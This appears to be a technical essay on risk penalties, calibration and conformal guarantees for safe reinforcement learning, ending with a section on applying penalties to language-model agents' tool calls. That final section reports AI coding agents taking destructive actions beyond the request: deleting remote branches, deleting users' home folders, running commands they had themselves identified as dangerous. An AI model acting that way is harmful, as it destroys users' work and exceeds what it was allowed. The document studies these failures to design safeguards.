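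However, the person arrives after the mistake. This is fine when a robot has pushed a mug out of reach, but not when the mug has injured someone. After asking for help, the agent can also act at random for a while to gather more examples of irreversible states. This made learning faster in a maze, but it would be reckless wherever a stuck agent can do further damage. To prevent the first accident, the agent has to ask before acting, as Plaut and colleagues' agents do in unfamiliar situations. Someone who knows the safe action must then be available at that moment.

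### Should the penalty start high or low?

Researchers disagree about how the weight on risk should change during training. Geibel's method starts close to the policy with the lowest risk and then gives more weight to the task value. García and Fernández's method also becomes less cautious, starting with almost no noise and increasing it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great. Neuneier and Mihatsch's method has a setting that ranges from ignoring risk to considering only the worst case, and they suggest starting with little risk aversion and increasing it later.

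Starting with a high weight protects the agent only if its early estimates rank the actions correctly. García and Fernández tested Geibel and Wysotzki's criterion, which scores an option by ξ·value − risk, equivalent to a penalty weight of 1/ξ. With ξ at 0, the agent considers only risk. It still took about 3,000 episodes with the helicopter and about 6,000 with a balancing pole to learn the risk function and start choosing safer actions. In a business simulation, the agent went bankrupt too few times to learn the risk function.

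A high initial weight therefore makes sense on a real machine whose risk critic has already learned from a simulator or old data, while a low one makes sense in the simulator, where crashes do no damage as the agent learns the task. Spoor and colleagues found in simulation that an automatic weight can beat the best fixed one, partly because it starts low. On a real machine, the same schedule would cause more falls. If the robot made 200 decisions with no penalty and then 800 with a weight of 158 and accurate estimates, it would fall about 9.5 times, compared with once if the weight were 158 throughout.

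Changing the danger weight over time is also odd in principle, because the weight represents how bad a fall is, and that doesn't change as the robot gains experience. The disagreement term can reflect the robot's growing knowledge without a schedule. If the term's spread matches the standard error of the estimated risk on the direct route, a weight of 50 gives a penalty that falls from 1.1 after 100 crossings to 0.11 after 10,000. However, models that share an error may agree too early, which would make the penalty too small.

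### False alarms that never get corrected

Accidents eventually correct an agent's underestimate of a risk, but an overestimate can last indefinitely because the agent avoids the action and gets no new data about it.

Overestimating the risk of one action can make the robot less safe overall. Suppose its critic estimates the detour's fall risk at 10% instead of the correct 0.1%. With a weight of 100 and a temperature of 1, the detour scores −2, the direct route 5 and waiting 6. The robot now takes the detour about once in 4,100 decisions and the direct route 26.9% of the time, up from 4.6%. As a result, it falls 13.4 times per 1,000 decisions instead of 3.1.

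With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimated risk of the detour drops to 1% after about 230 safe crossings. The robot rarely takes the detour at first, so this requires about 48,000 decisions, during which it falls more than 600 times on the direct route. Masking every action with an estimated risk above 1% would prevent those falls, but it would also block the detour forever. If an operator can attach a safety line to the robot for 230 crossings, the estimate can improve without any of these falls.

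Some false alarms do little harm. In the maze experiment from *When to Ask for Help*, the classifier marked everything except the path to the goal as irreversible, including many places from which the agent could return. The paper describes this as an advantage because it leaves the agent less to explore. This is true only while the goal stays in the same place, since a new goal elsewhere in the maze would lie in a region the agent has learned to avoid.

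### Exploring with optimistic estimates

A false alarm of this kind probably kept WCSAC from finding the safe path in some runs of the guarded maze described earlier. To address this problem, McCarthy and colleagues propose ORAC, which judges poorly known actions optimistically.

ORAC keeps several critics for reward and several for cost. When it explores, it estimates reward as the reward critics' mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and cost as the cost critics' mean minus a multiple of theirs. It then shifts the policy's usual action a limited distance towards the action that looks best under these optimistic estimates. The weight on cost rises when even the optimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit, and falls otherwise. The shift shrinks to zero by the end of training.

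In the penalised softmax, this reverses the sign of the disagreement term for cost. Suppose one critic estimates the detour's risk at 0.1% and another at 19.9%. The mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 9.9%. Adding one standard deviation gives 19.9%, and the robot almost never takes the detour. Subtracting it gives 0.1%, and the robot takes the detour 83% of the time. It soon learns which estimate is right, but if the higher one is right, it learns this by falling.

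When the guard appeared 15% of the time, ORAC needed about 230,000 steps on average to settle on the safe path, compared with 308,000 for WCSAC. When the guard appeared 10% of the time, the figures were 263,000 and 425,000. These averages count failed runs as 500,000 steps. McCarthy and colleagues also placed a small extra reward in one corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the safe path, so optimism wasn't the only thing encouraging exploration.

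Optimism doesn't always lead to more violations. Early in training on the PointGoal1 navigation task, ORAC had lower costs and higher rewards than WCSAC. In a task of managing a building's energy during power cuts, ORAC earned more reward, and both methods kept their cost in the worst 5% of runs below the limit of 720 (703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC). However, McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. It is best suited to a simulator, or to actions whose worst plausible outcome is acceptable.

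### A guarantee during learning, and what it assumes

Mazumdar and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy their agent uses during learning has a probability of at most p of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal. The agent follows a known safe policy until it has enough data to compute a better one that meets this limit even with a margin added for estimation error.

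The method adds an entropy term that gives more weight to randomness where the estimates are poor. This term makes the policy change smoothly as the data change. Without it, the policy would come from a linear program, whose solution can jump when the data change slightly. The term also improves the theoretical bound on regret, which is the performance lost during learning compared with the best policy within the limit. It removes the factor 1/(p − pₛ) from the bound, where pₛ is the risk of the safe starting policy. If p is 0.001 and pₛ is 0.0009, this factor is 10,000.

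The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Besides a finite list of states, it requires that every policy eventually reach the goal. The designer must also know a safe action for every state next to an unsafe one, or for every state if the states next to danger are unknown. If an episode can last up to T steps, the chance that this action leads directly to an unsafe state must be at most p/T. With p at 0.001 and T at 100, that is one in 100,000, so the designer needs very good knowledge of the risks before learning begins.

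Mazumdar and colleagues infer the limit T from the assumption that every episode eventually ends, but the limit has to be assumed separately. A robot that fails to leave a room on 20% of its attempts will eventually get out, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees that it will.

The test problem had five states and two actions, and the results were averaged over five runs. The agent stayed within the risk limit throughout, and its performance was steadier and better with the entropy term than without it. However, the limit was 50%, which would permit an average of 500 failures in 1,000 episodes.

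A strict limit would make learning very slow. Suppose the limit in the same problem were 0.001, δ were 0.01 and the agent planned for ten million episodes. Even if an action's outcome never varied, the error margin in their formula would stay above 0.001 until the agent had tried that action about 1.7 million times. The agent would have to keep following its initial safe policy until it had tried at least one of the actions available in the starting state that many times.

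## Checking the risk estimates and testing the finished policy

Penalties, masks and shields all depend on risk estimates. If a critic predicts a 0.1% risk for actions that fail 0.4% of the time, a policy that meets its harm budget according to those predictions can exceed it in use. A designer therefore has to check whether the critic's predictions match what happens and whether the finished policy stays within the budget.

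### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A critic is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of actions with a predicted risk of 5% end in failure. According to *EigenSafe* (2025), however, safety critics typically learn surrogate values, such as barrier scores, that don't correspond to the probability of staying safe.

To check a critic, the designer records the predicted risk of each action the agent takes and whether a failure followed, then groups the actions by predicted risk. The recorded outcome has to cover the same period as the prediction, so if the critic predicts failures within 200 steps, the designer has to follow each action for 200 steps. Steps from the same run also tend to fail together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) avoids this problem in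 its calibration data by drawing only one state from each run.

Suppose 20,000 recorded actions give these results:

| Predicted risk | Actions | Average prediction | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 0.5% to 2% | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 55 | 1.1% |
| 2% to 10% | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 190 | 4.8% |
| Above 10% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 175 | 17.5% |

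The critic predicted 460 failures in total, which matches the number that occurred, but actions in the lowest-risk group failed four times as often as predicted. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, because the 95% confidence interval for that group's failure rate, about 0.29% to 0.54%, lies entirely above the predicted rate.

The lowest-risk group matters most because a penalised policy takes most of its actions from it. If the policy takes 95% of its actions from that group and 5% from the next, the critic predicts about 1.5 failures per 1,000 decisions, while the observed frequencies give a rate of 4.4.

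*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) plots observed frequencies against grouped predictions, with confidence intervals, and proposes a one-sided standard for safety. Events predicted to be safe with probability p must turn out safe at least that often. The highest-risk group above meets this standard because it failed less often than predicted, but a critic that rated every action as certain to fail would meet it too. Overestimates can also cause accidents, as they did when an overestimate of the detour's risk sent the robot back to the direct route, so the designer should record errors in both directions.

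Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. If 2.3% of all actions fail, a critic that predicts 2.3% for every action is perfectly calibrated, but its penalties cancel in the softmax.

### Recalibrating on held-out data

The simplest correction replaces each prediction with the observed frequency for its group, so predictions in the lowest group become 0.4%. The frequencies have to come from data the critic didn't train on, because a critic usually fits its training data better than new cases. Checking the corrected critic requires a third set of data.

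This correction gives every action in a group the same risk, so the danger term no longer separates them. A smooth curve that always rises with the original prediction avoids this. But it keeps the critic's ranking of actions, so it can't correct the order when the critic rates a dangerous action as less risky than a safe one.

### The error caused by choosing low estimates

Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 5%, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages 5 − 1.54 × 2 = 1.9%. A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate therefore has an average estimated risk of 1.9% but fails 5% of the time.

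| Number of actions | Average of the lowest estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% |

A softmax policy sometimes takes other actions, which makes the error a little smaller. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a minimum can't be higher than the minimum of the averages. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing the problem as the "optimizer's curse". It also explains that the right correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to choose the best option or to know how good the chosen one is.

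In the example, the choice itself does no harm because all ten actions are equally risky. Adding 3.1 percentage points to every estimate would correct the reported risk but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. Now suppose an eleventh action has a known risk of 3%. In 82% of cases, at least one of the ten estimates is below 3%, and the policy then takes a 5% risk when it could have taken a 3% one. Adding the correction only to the ten uncertain estimates makes this mistake much rarer.

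Even a critic that is calibrated within each group can underestimate the risk of a new policy. Suppose the critic predicts a 1% risk for both slow and fast moves, when the true risks are 0.2% and 1.8%. If the recorded data contain equal numbers of each, 1% of the moves in the group fail, so the critic passes the check. A new policy that earns more reward for speed will mostly choose the fast moves and fail nearly twice as often as predicted.

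Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large this error can be. They simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data constructed so that no assignment could improve employment over a random one. When they used the same predictive model to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, the estimated gain was around 60%. Published studies of real refugee matching had used similar methods and reported gains of 22% to 75%, though one of the research groups has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model.

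Choosing a policy with one model and evaluating it with another, trained on separate data, doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues give examples in which both models are accurate, stable and calibrated but share a bias that the chosen policy exploits. A second risk critic therefore can't replace counting the robot's falls.

### A new policy produces new data

Any change of policy, including one from a large change in the penalty weight, can make a critic's long-run estimates wrong. If the old policy slowed down after going through a door and the new one speeds up, data from the old policy no longer show the risk of going through. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly points out that a safety threshold set using one policy's runs isn't directly valid for the next policy.

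The designer therefore has to repeat the calibration check on the new policy's actions. If the designer then corrects the critic, the action probabilities change again and the check must be repeated. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds repeated checking into shielded learning by alternating two phases. One phase proposes a larger safe region, and the agent uses that region only if it passes a separate certification phase.

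### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses any model's past errors to set a limit that its next error will stay within with a chosen probability. Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian, and a model predicts where the pedestrian will walk. The designer records 99 walks that the model didn't train on and measures how far each pedestrian strayed from the predicted path. For a 90% probability that the next pedestrian stays within the limit, the designer sets the limit at the 90th smallest of these distances. The designer then keeps the car at least that distance plus a safety margin from the predicted path.

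This works because the next pedestrian's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In general, with n past cases and an accepted error rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If α is 0.1%, the designer needs at least 999 cases, because with fewer, k would be larger than n.

The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this assumption, but a walk recorded in summer and one recorded on an icy morning usually don't.

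The same calculation can set the threshold of a mask. Suppose a designer has 99 recorded actions that led to failure and sorts them by predicted risk. If the mask blocks every action whose predicted risk is at or above the fifth-lowest value in that list, it has at least a 95% chance of blocking the next action that would lead to failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a conformal threshold on predicted failure to decide when a robot that might spill a bottle should switch to a fallback controller.

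### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction limits how often an error occurs. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, limits the expected amount of harm. If harm in each case lies between 0 and 1, the procedure is:

1. Choose a harm budget α and a list of possible settings, such as thresholds for a mask.
2. Work out how much harm each setting would have allowed in each of n held-out cases.
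3. For each setting, add up the harm, add 1 for the unseen next case, and divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the least restrictive setting for which the result is at most α.

Suppose the robot waits whenever the mask blocks its proposed action, waiting is harmless, and the budget is 1%. With 999 held-out trips, the results might be:

| The mask blocks predicted risks above | Falls | (Falls + 1) / 1,000 |
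|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 8 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 14 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 31 | 3.2% |

If the designer sets the threshold at 1%, the expected harm on the next trip is at most 1%, averaged over both the next trip and the random choice of held-out trips. For a particular set of 999 held-out trips, the expected harm can exceed 1% if that set happened to contain unusually few falls.

The version of the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires that the cases are exchangeable and that harm never increases as the setting gets stricter. The mask in the example meets the second condition because it replaces actions only with waiting.

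The original conformal risk control procedure assumes that raising the tuned parameter never increases the loss, which may not hold for a penalty weight. Raising the weight always lowers the average predicted risk at a decision, but it can raise the true risk by moving the policy towards an action whose risk the critic underestimates. Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original procedure can then fail arbitrarily badly. He proves a replacement guarantee that depends on stability, which is how little the result changes when one case is added or removed.

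*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that when one of m settings is chosen using n held-out cases, the expected harm can exceed the budget by an amount on the order of √(log(m)/n). For 20 penalty weights and 10,000 cases, that is about 1.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points takes about three million cases. For a strict budget, it is therefore better to choose the weight by other means and test the finished policy separately.

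### Why sequential decisions break the assumption

The steps of a single run are not exchangeable, because each action affects the states that follow. Treating each whole run as one case solves this if the policy stays fixed and the runs are independent, but not if the policy changes or other people react to it. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges that its conformal guarantees may no longer hold if the robot's interactions substantially change the data.

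Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Their method recalibrates after every policy update and adds a margin for how much the update could change the pedestrian's path:

new radius = recalibrated radius + sensitivity × change in policy

The sensitivity is an upper limit on how strongly the pedestrian's path depends on the car's controls. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the radius in 90% of runs. With the margin, the method met this target and settled on a radius of about 0.78. Methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54, and the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within it fell to nearly zero. With recalibration but no margin, that share was also nearly zero at first, then recovered as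 the policy settled. The failures were severe partly because the researchers deliberately used a prediction model that ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car.

In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. The method started with a radius of 8 metres, measured a requirement of about 1.31 metres, and moved only part of the way there, to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, where 0.6 reflects how strongly the radius affects the other aircraft. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 metre. None of the methods had a collision in this test, because the other quadcopters had also learned to avoid them. The radius settled, but the convergence proof doesn't cover this test because it requires the factor of 0.6 to be below 1/3.

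Another approach adjusts a setting after each observed loss and bounds the average loss for any sequence of events, without assuming exchangeability. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) introduced it, and *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) states a version of the bound. If the setting starts 1 unit from a value known to be safe and moves in steps of 0.01, the bound allows about 100 more failures than the target average loss permits, however long the system runs. That many extra failures is reasonable if they are near misses but not if they are injuries.

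### Conformal methods for choosing a policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. If π₀ is the safe policy and π₁ the new one, the combined policy is

π(a) ∝ min(π₁(a), β·π₀(a))

A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the new one. With the robot's earlier safe policy, which takes the detour 98% of the time, and the original softmax without penalties as the new policy, the results are:

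| β | Direct route | Falls per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 21.9 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 43.5 |

The designer doesn't know the last column, so the method estimates it from the safe policy's records. It weights each recorded outcome by how much more or less often the combined policy would take that action than the safe policy, and adds one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight. It then raises β in steps and keeps the last value before the estimate first exceeds the budget. With a budget of 3 falls per 1,000 decisions, the method would need about 34,000 recorded decisions to accept β = 0.5, even if the observed frequencies exactly matched the true risks.

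The expected harm is at most α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where α is the harm budget, B is the largest possible harm in one case, and ε measures the relative change in β when one record changes. If α is 0.1%, B is 1 and ε is 1%, the second term adds about 1 percentage point, ten times the budget. The guarantee also assumes exact weights, while the experiments used approximations.

In tests on choosing training data for a predictive model, the method kept violations at the 20% target while reducing the model's error. In a simulated sequence-design task, over 80% of the proposed sequences were unusable without the method. Limits above 60% slightly improved the final results because the program wasted fewer attempts. A violation in these tests wasted an attempt rather than causing an accident, and the limits were far looser than a robot would need.

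Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, measure harm relative to doing nothing. Their method treats a person only if a conformal p-value, which is small when harm is unlikely, is at most α. Among m people, the expected number harmed is then at most mα. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so the method uses observable substitutes for harm. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 5% of people would also meet a 5% limit, even if the treatment harmed everyone treated. A designer who uses such a guarantee should therefore also report harm as a share of the actions taken.

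Tabbara and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the threshold at which a simulated car switches from its normal controller to a learned safe one, then tested the combined controller on runs it drove itself. Without the safe controller, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With one of five separately trained safety models, the rate was between 2% and 22%, and with all five combined it was 4%. The worst model's extra caution made it less safe, because it switched so early that its safe controller met situations it hadn't trained on. Fifty trials are too few to distinguish the better versions, since two failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%.

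### How many trials a rare failure needs

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Three thousand trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure probability. The test certificate of Tabbara and colleagues gives the same limit when no run fails.

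Each failure raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit | Trials needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,760 |

A policy that only just meets the budget will usually fail the test. With the direct route masked, the robot falls 0.88 times per 1,000 decisions, which is within a budget of 1 but gives it only a 7% chance of completing 3,000 decisions without a fall. At 0.1 falls per 1,000, the chance is 74%. The designer should therefore aim for a risk well below the budget or plan a longer test.

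The team has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. A policy with a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes the 3,000-trial test 5% of the time. If the team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Releasing a policy that passed this way would repeat the error of choosing the lowest estimate.

Trials must also be independent. Three thousand decisions on one dry day provide little evidence about icy days. If the designer allows at most a 1% chance of any fall in a run of 1,000 decisions, the test needs 300 independent runs without a fall, which is 300,000 decisions in total.

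### Stress tests and importance sampling

A stress test creates difficult conditions, such as ice, a failed sensor or a large error in a task value. It finds faults much sooner than ordinary testing, but its failure rate differs from the rate in normal use. If the robot falls in 5 of 100 runs on ice, and one run in 1,000 is icy in normal use, ice adds about 0.005 percentage points to the overall risk of a fall per run.

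Importance sampling corrects risk estimates from simulations in which the designer has made a hazard more common. It weights each outcome by its normal probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose one run in 1,000 is normally icy, half of the icy runs end in a fall, and the robot never falls otherwise. The true risk of a fall is 0.05% per run. If the designer makes half of 1,000 simulated runs icy, about 250 end in a fall, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated risk is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.05%, with a standard error of about 5.5% of its value. Ordinary simulation needs about 670,000 runs to be as precise.

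The method works poorly if the designer makes the wrong hazard more common. A fall in a dry run has a weight of about 2, so just one would raise the estimate from 0.05% to 0.25%. If falls in dry runs are so rare that none occurs in the test, the estimate leaves them out. The simulator also has to reproduce the hazard correctly.

The same weighting can estimate a new policy's risk from an old policy's records, without running the new one. Bastani and colleagues call this inverse probability weighting and describe it as the gold standard for evaluating a policy on held-out data from a randomised trial. It suits softmax policies because they give the probability of every action taken. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. A masked policy never takes the blocked actions, so its records contain no evidence about them.

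Importance sampling can have high variance, especially over long runs, because the weights for each action are multiplied together. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that run has a weight of about 3,300. One fall in such a run could dominate the estimate.

### An acceptance procedure

A designer can combine these checks as follows:

1. Write down the harm budget, the period it covers, the number of test runs and the number of permitted failures.
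2. Train the policy and critic on one set of data, then set thresholds and recalibrate on another.
3. Freeze the policy, including its critic, weights, temperature, masks and fallback rule.
4. Run stress tests, including a wrong task value, a missing penalty term and a state in which every action is blocked.
5. Run the planned number of independent trials, in a simulator first and then under supervision, using new conditions.
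6. Accept the policy only if it meets the criteria from the first step. After any change, repeat the test with new data.

The fourth step includes blocked states because using the same safety threshold in every state can leave the agent with no allowed action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses such a threshold and acknowledges this problem.

For each decision, the program should log the state, the value and penalties of every action, the penalty weights and temperature, the probabilities before and after masking, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. From this log, the designer can compute the probabilities the policy would have given each action under a different penalty weight, and reweight the outcomes accordingly.

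The test report should give:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Violations in training | Total number, including those during data collection |
| Violations in use | Rate per run with its 95% upper limit, and the average cost of the worst tenth of runs |
| Reward lost | Difference from the unpenalised policy, measured in a simulator |
| Interventions | Share of decisions that the mask or shield changed, with uses of the fallback rule counted separately |
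| Blocked harmless actions | Share of actions with an acceptable true risk that the mask or shield blocked |

A mask has no visible interventions, because the agent never proposes a blocked action. The designer can instead report the probability the mask removed, which is 86.7% for the robot's direct route.

Blocked harmless actions are the hardest to count, since a blocked action has no outcome. The designer has to repeat each blocked action many times in a simulator and compare its failure rate with the threshold. A single harmless outcome doesn't show that the block was a mistake, because 95% of crossings by the direct route are harmless.

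Different faults produce different combinations of results:

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest-risk group fails more often than predicted | The policy is choosing actions that the critic underestimates | Recalibrate on the policy's own runs, then test again |
| One-step predictions are accurate, but runs exceed the budget | The critic doesn't look far enough ahead, or small risks add up | Lengthen the horizon or limit the risk of the whole run |
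| Most failures follow an intervention | The shield acts too late, or its fallback is unsafe | Intervene earlier and test the fallback separately |
| Failures occur with low predicted risk and little disagreement | The data or the model leaves out a hazard | Add the hazard to the data and the stress tests |
| Few violations, much reward lost and many harmless actions blocked | The threshold is too strict, or the critic raises false alarms | Collect supervised data on the blocked actions |
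| Few violations in the test but many in use | Conditions have changed, or people are reacting to the policy | Return to the earlier policy and recalibrate |

The last pattern takes time to detect. A policy that fails once in 1,000 decisions on average will have 17 or more failures in 10,000 decisions less than 3% of the time, so 17 failures would be strong evidence that the rate has risen. Near misses and changes in the predicted risks usually give an earlier warning.

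## Applying the penalties to language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, such as shell commands, database queries or payment requests, which other software carries out. Its softmax gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and each call consists of many tokens. The harm comes from the whole call, but the model never computes a single score for "delete the database" from which a designer could subtract a penalty.

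### Why a penalty on tokens fails

At each position, the softmax assigns a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary, and a command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The simplest penalty lowers the logits of tokens that look dangerous, such as `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files.

Penalising a single token misses other ways of doing the same damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a coding agent, warns that a request like "clean the folder" can lead to `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd` or several other destructive commands. Suppose an agent deletes the folder with `rm` 60% of the time, deletes it with one of three other commands 35% of the time, and moves the files to a recoverable bin 5% of the time. At temperature 1, a penalty of 5 on the token `rm` lowers the chance of permanent deletion only from 95% to 88%, because most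 of the lost probability moves to the other three commands. The same penalty on all four commands lowers the chance to 11%.

A token penalty also suppresses harmless text. The agent becomes less likely to write a warning about `rm` or to use Docker's `--rm` option, which only removes a temporary container after use.

Even the full text of a command may not determine its effect. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. The model tried to set HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary directory, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. A command to delete `$HOME` has the same tokens whether the variable points to the temporary directory or the personal folder.

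### Reweighting complete proposals

A designer can instead apply the penalty to whole actions:

1. Draw several complete proposals from the model.
2. Merge proposals that would have the same effect, and keep count of how many there were.
3. Estimate the risk and irreversibility of each distinct proposal.
4. Multiply each count by exp(−λ·risk/τ), where λ·risk stands for the total penalty.
5. Draw one proposal with probability proportional to the result.

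Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only local ones. Suppose eight proposals for this request come out as follows, with a weight of 20 on the permanent loss of somebody's work and a temperature of 1:

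| Proposal | Copies | Risk of loss | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete matching remote branches | 5 | 30% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Delete merged local branches | 2 | 1% | 25% | 61.8% |
| List the branches and ask | 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 37.7% |

The average risk falls from 19% to 0.8%. The counts reflect the model's preferences. If each distinct proposal counted only once, a strange idea that came up once would start with the same weight as one that came up five times. Merging also gives equivalent commands the same risk estimate. Without it, five versions of the same deletion would get five noisy estimates, and the policy would favour the version whose estimate happened to be lowest.

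With unlimited draws, this procedure gives exactly the reference-policy form of the penalised softmax, with the language model as the reference. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other policy scores lower on the objective this softmax maximises, by τ times that policy's divergence from the softmax.

With few draws, the match is only approximate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same procedure for a reward between 0 and 1. If the reward is one minus the risk, the theorem limits the relative loss of expected reward to M/(M + n), where n is the number of draws, M = 1/w − 1, and w is the average of exp(−λ·risk/τ). In the branch example, w is 0.33, so M is about 2 and the limit is 20% for eight draws and 2% for a hundred. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the ideal reweighted policy closely with 8,192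 sampled responses per prompt, which would take a lot of compute before every tool call.

### When every proposal is harmful

With reweighting, the agent can still only choose among the proposals it has drawn. If 90% of the model's proposals are harmful, all eight draws are harmful with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. Their penalties are then roughly equal and cancel, so the agent takes a harmful action however large λ is. It takes 44 draws to bring the probability that all of them are harmful below 1%.

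More draws don't help if the model has misunderstood the request. Suppose it misreads nine requests in ten and proposes only harmful actions for those nine. The overall rate of harmful proposals is still 90%, but for 90% of requests, every draw is harmful, whether there are eight draws or 8,000.

The designer therefore has to add a safe option, such as stopping or asking the user, to every set of proposals. If all eight proposals have a penalty of 6 and the safe option counts as one extra copy with no penalty, the agent picks the safe option 98% of the time. However, the agent also asks more often when it doesn't need to. In the branch example, the extra copy would raise the chance of asking from 38% to 55%. Counting the safe option as a tenth of a copy raises that chance only to 40%, and the agent still picks the safe option 83% of the time when all eight proposals have a penalty of 6.

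Stopping isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new copies unusable, so the safe option is sometimes to restore the previous state and then ask.

### Estimating the risk of a tool call

The penalty should depend on how much an error would lose as well as how likely it is. *CASEL* (2026), which proposes a checking layer between an agent and its tools, compares a search and an irreversible transfer that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If having to repeat a wrong search counts as a loss of 1 unit and a wrong transfer as a loss of 1,000, the expected losses are 0.2 and 200. The penalty should also vary among actions that change something, because some edits are easy to reverse.

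The agent's own model can estimate risk, but those estimates don't reliably affect what the agent does. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) found that models often identify a command that wipes a whole disk as dangerous when asked directly, but miss the same kind of risk in a record of an agent's actions, or carry out the command themselves. Tang and colleagues therefore added a separate verifier, along with a component that rewrites the specific actions as an abstract description before the verifier judges them. Together these reduced the execution of risky actions by 55.3% compared with an agent that had only a basic prompt, which still leaves almost half of them.

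In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the specification treats these labels as hints. A risk estimator shouldn't treat a missing "destructive" label as evidence that a tool is safe.

The harm an action does often depends more on the state of the system than on which tool the agent uses. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so it can destroy a day's work if there are many but does little harm if there are none. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's classifier now receives the repository's status before it evaluates such a command.

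### Guiding the model token by token

Sampling whole proposals wastes computation when most of them are bad. In principle, a program can get the same result while the model writes, by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by

the average of exp(−λ·risk/τ) over all the ways the model might finish the action after that token

and rescaling. This differs from the crude token penalty because the factor depends on where the command is heading. Suppose an agent has started a command with `rm -rf`, and would finish it with a harmless build folder 95% of the time and with the user's personal folder 5% of the time. If deleting the personal folder has a risk of 1 and λ/τ is 20, the factor for starting the command is about 0.95, so the agent can still start it. When it comes to the folder's name, the factor for the personal folder is about 2 in a billion.

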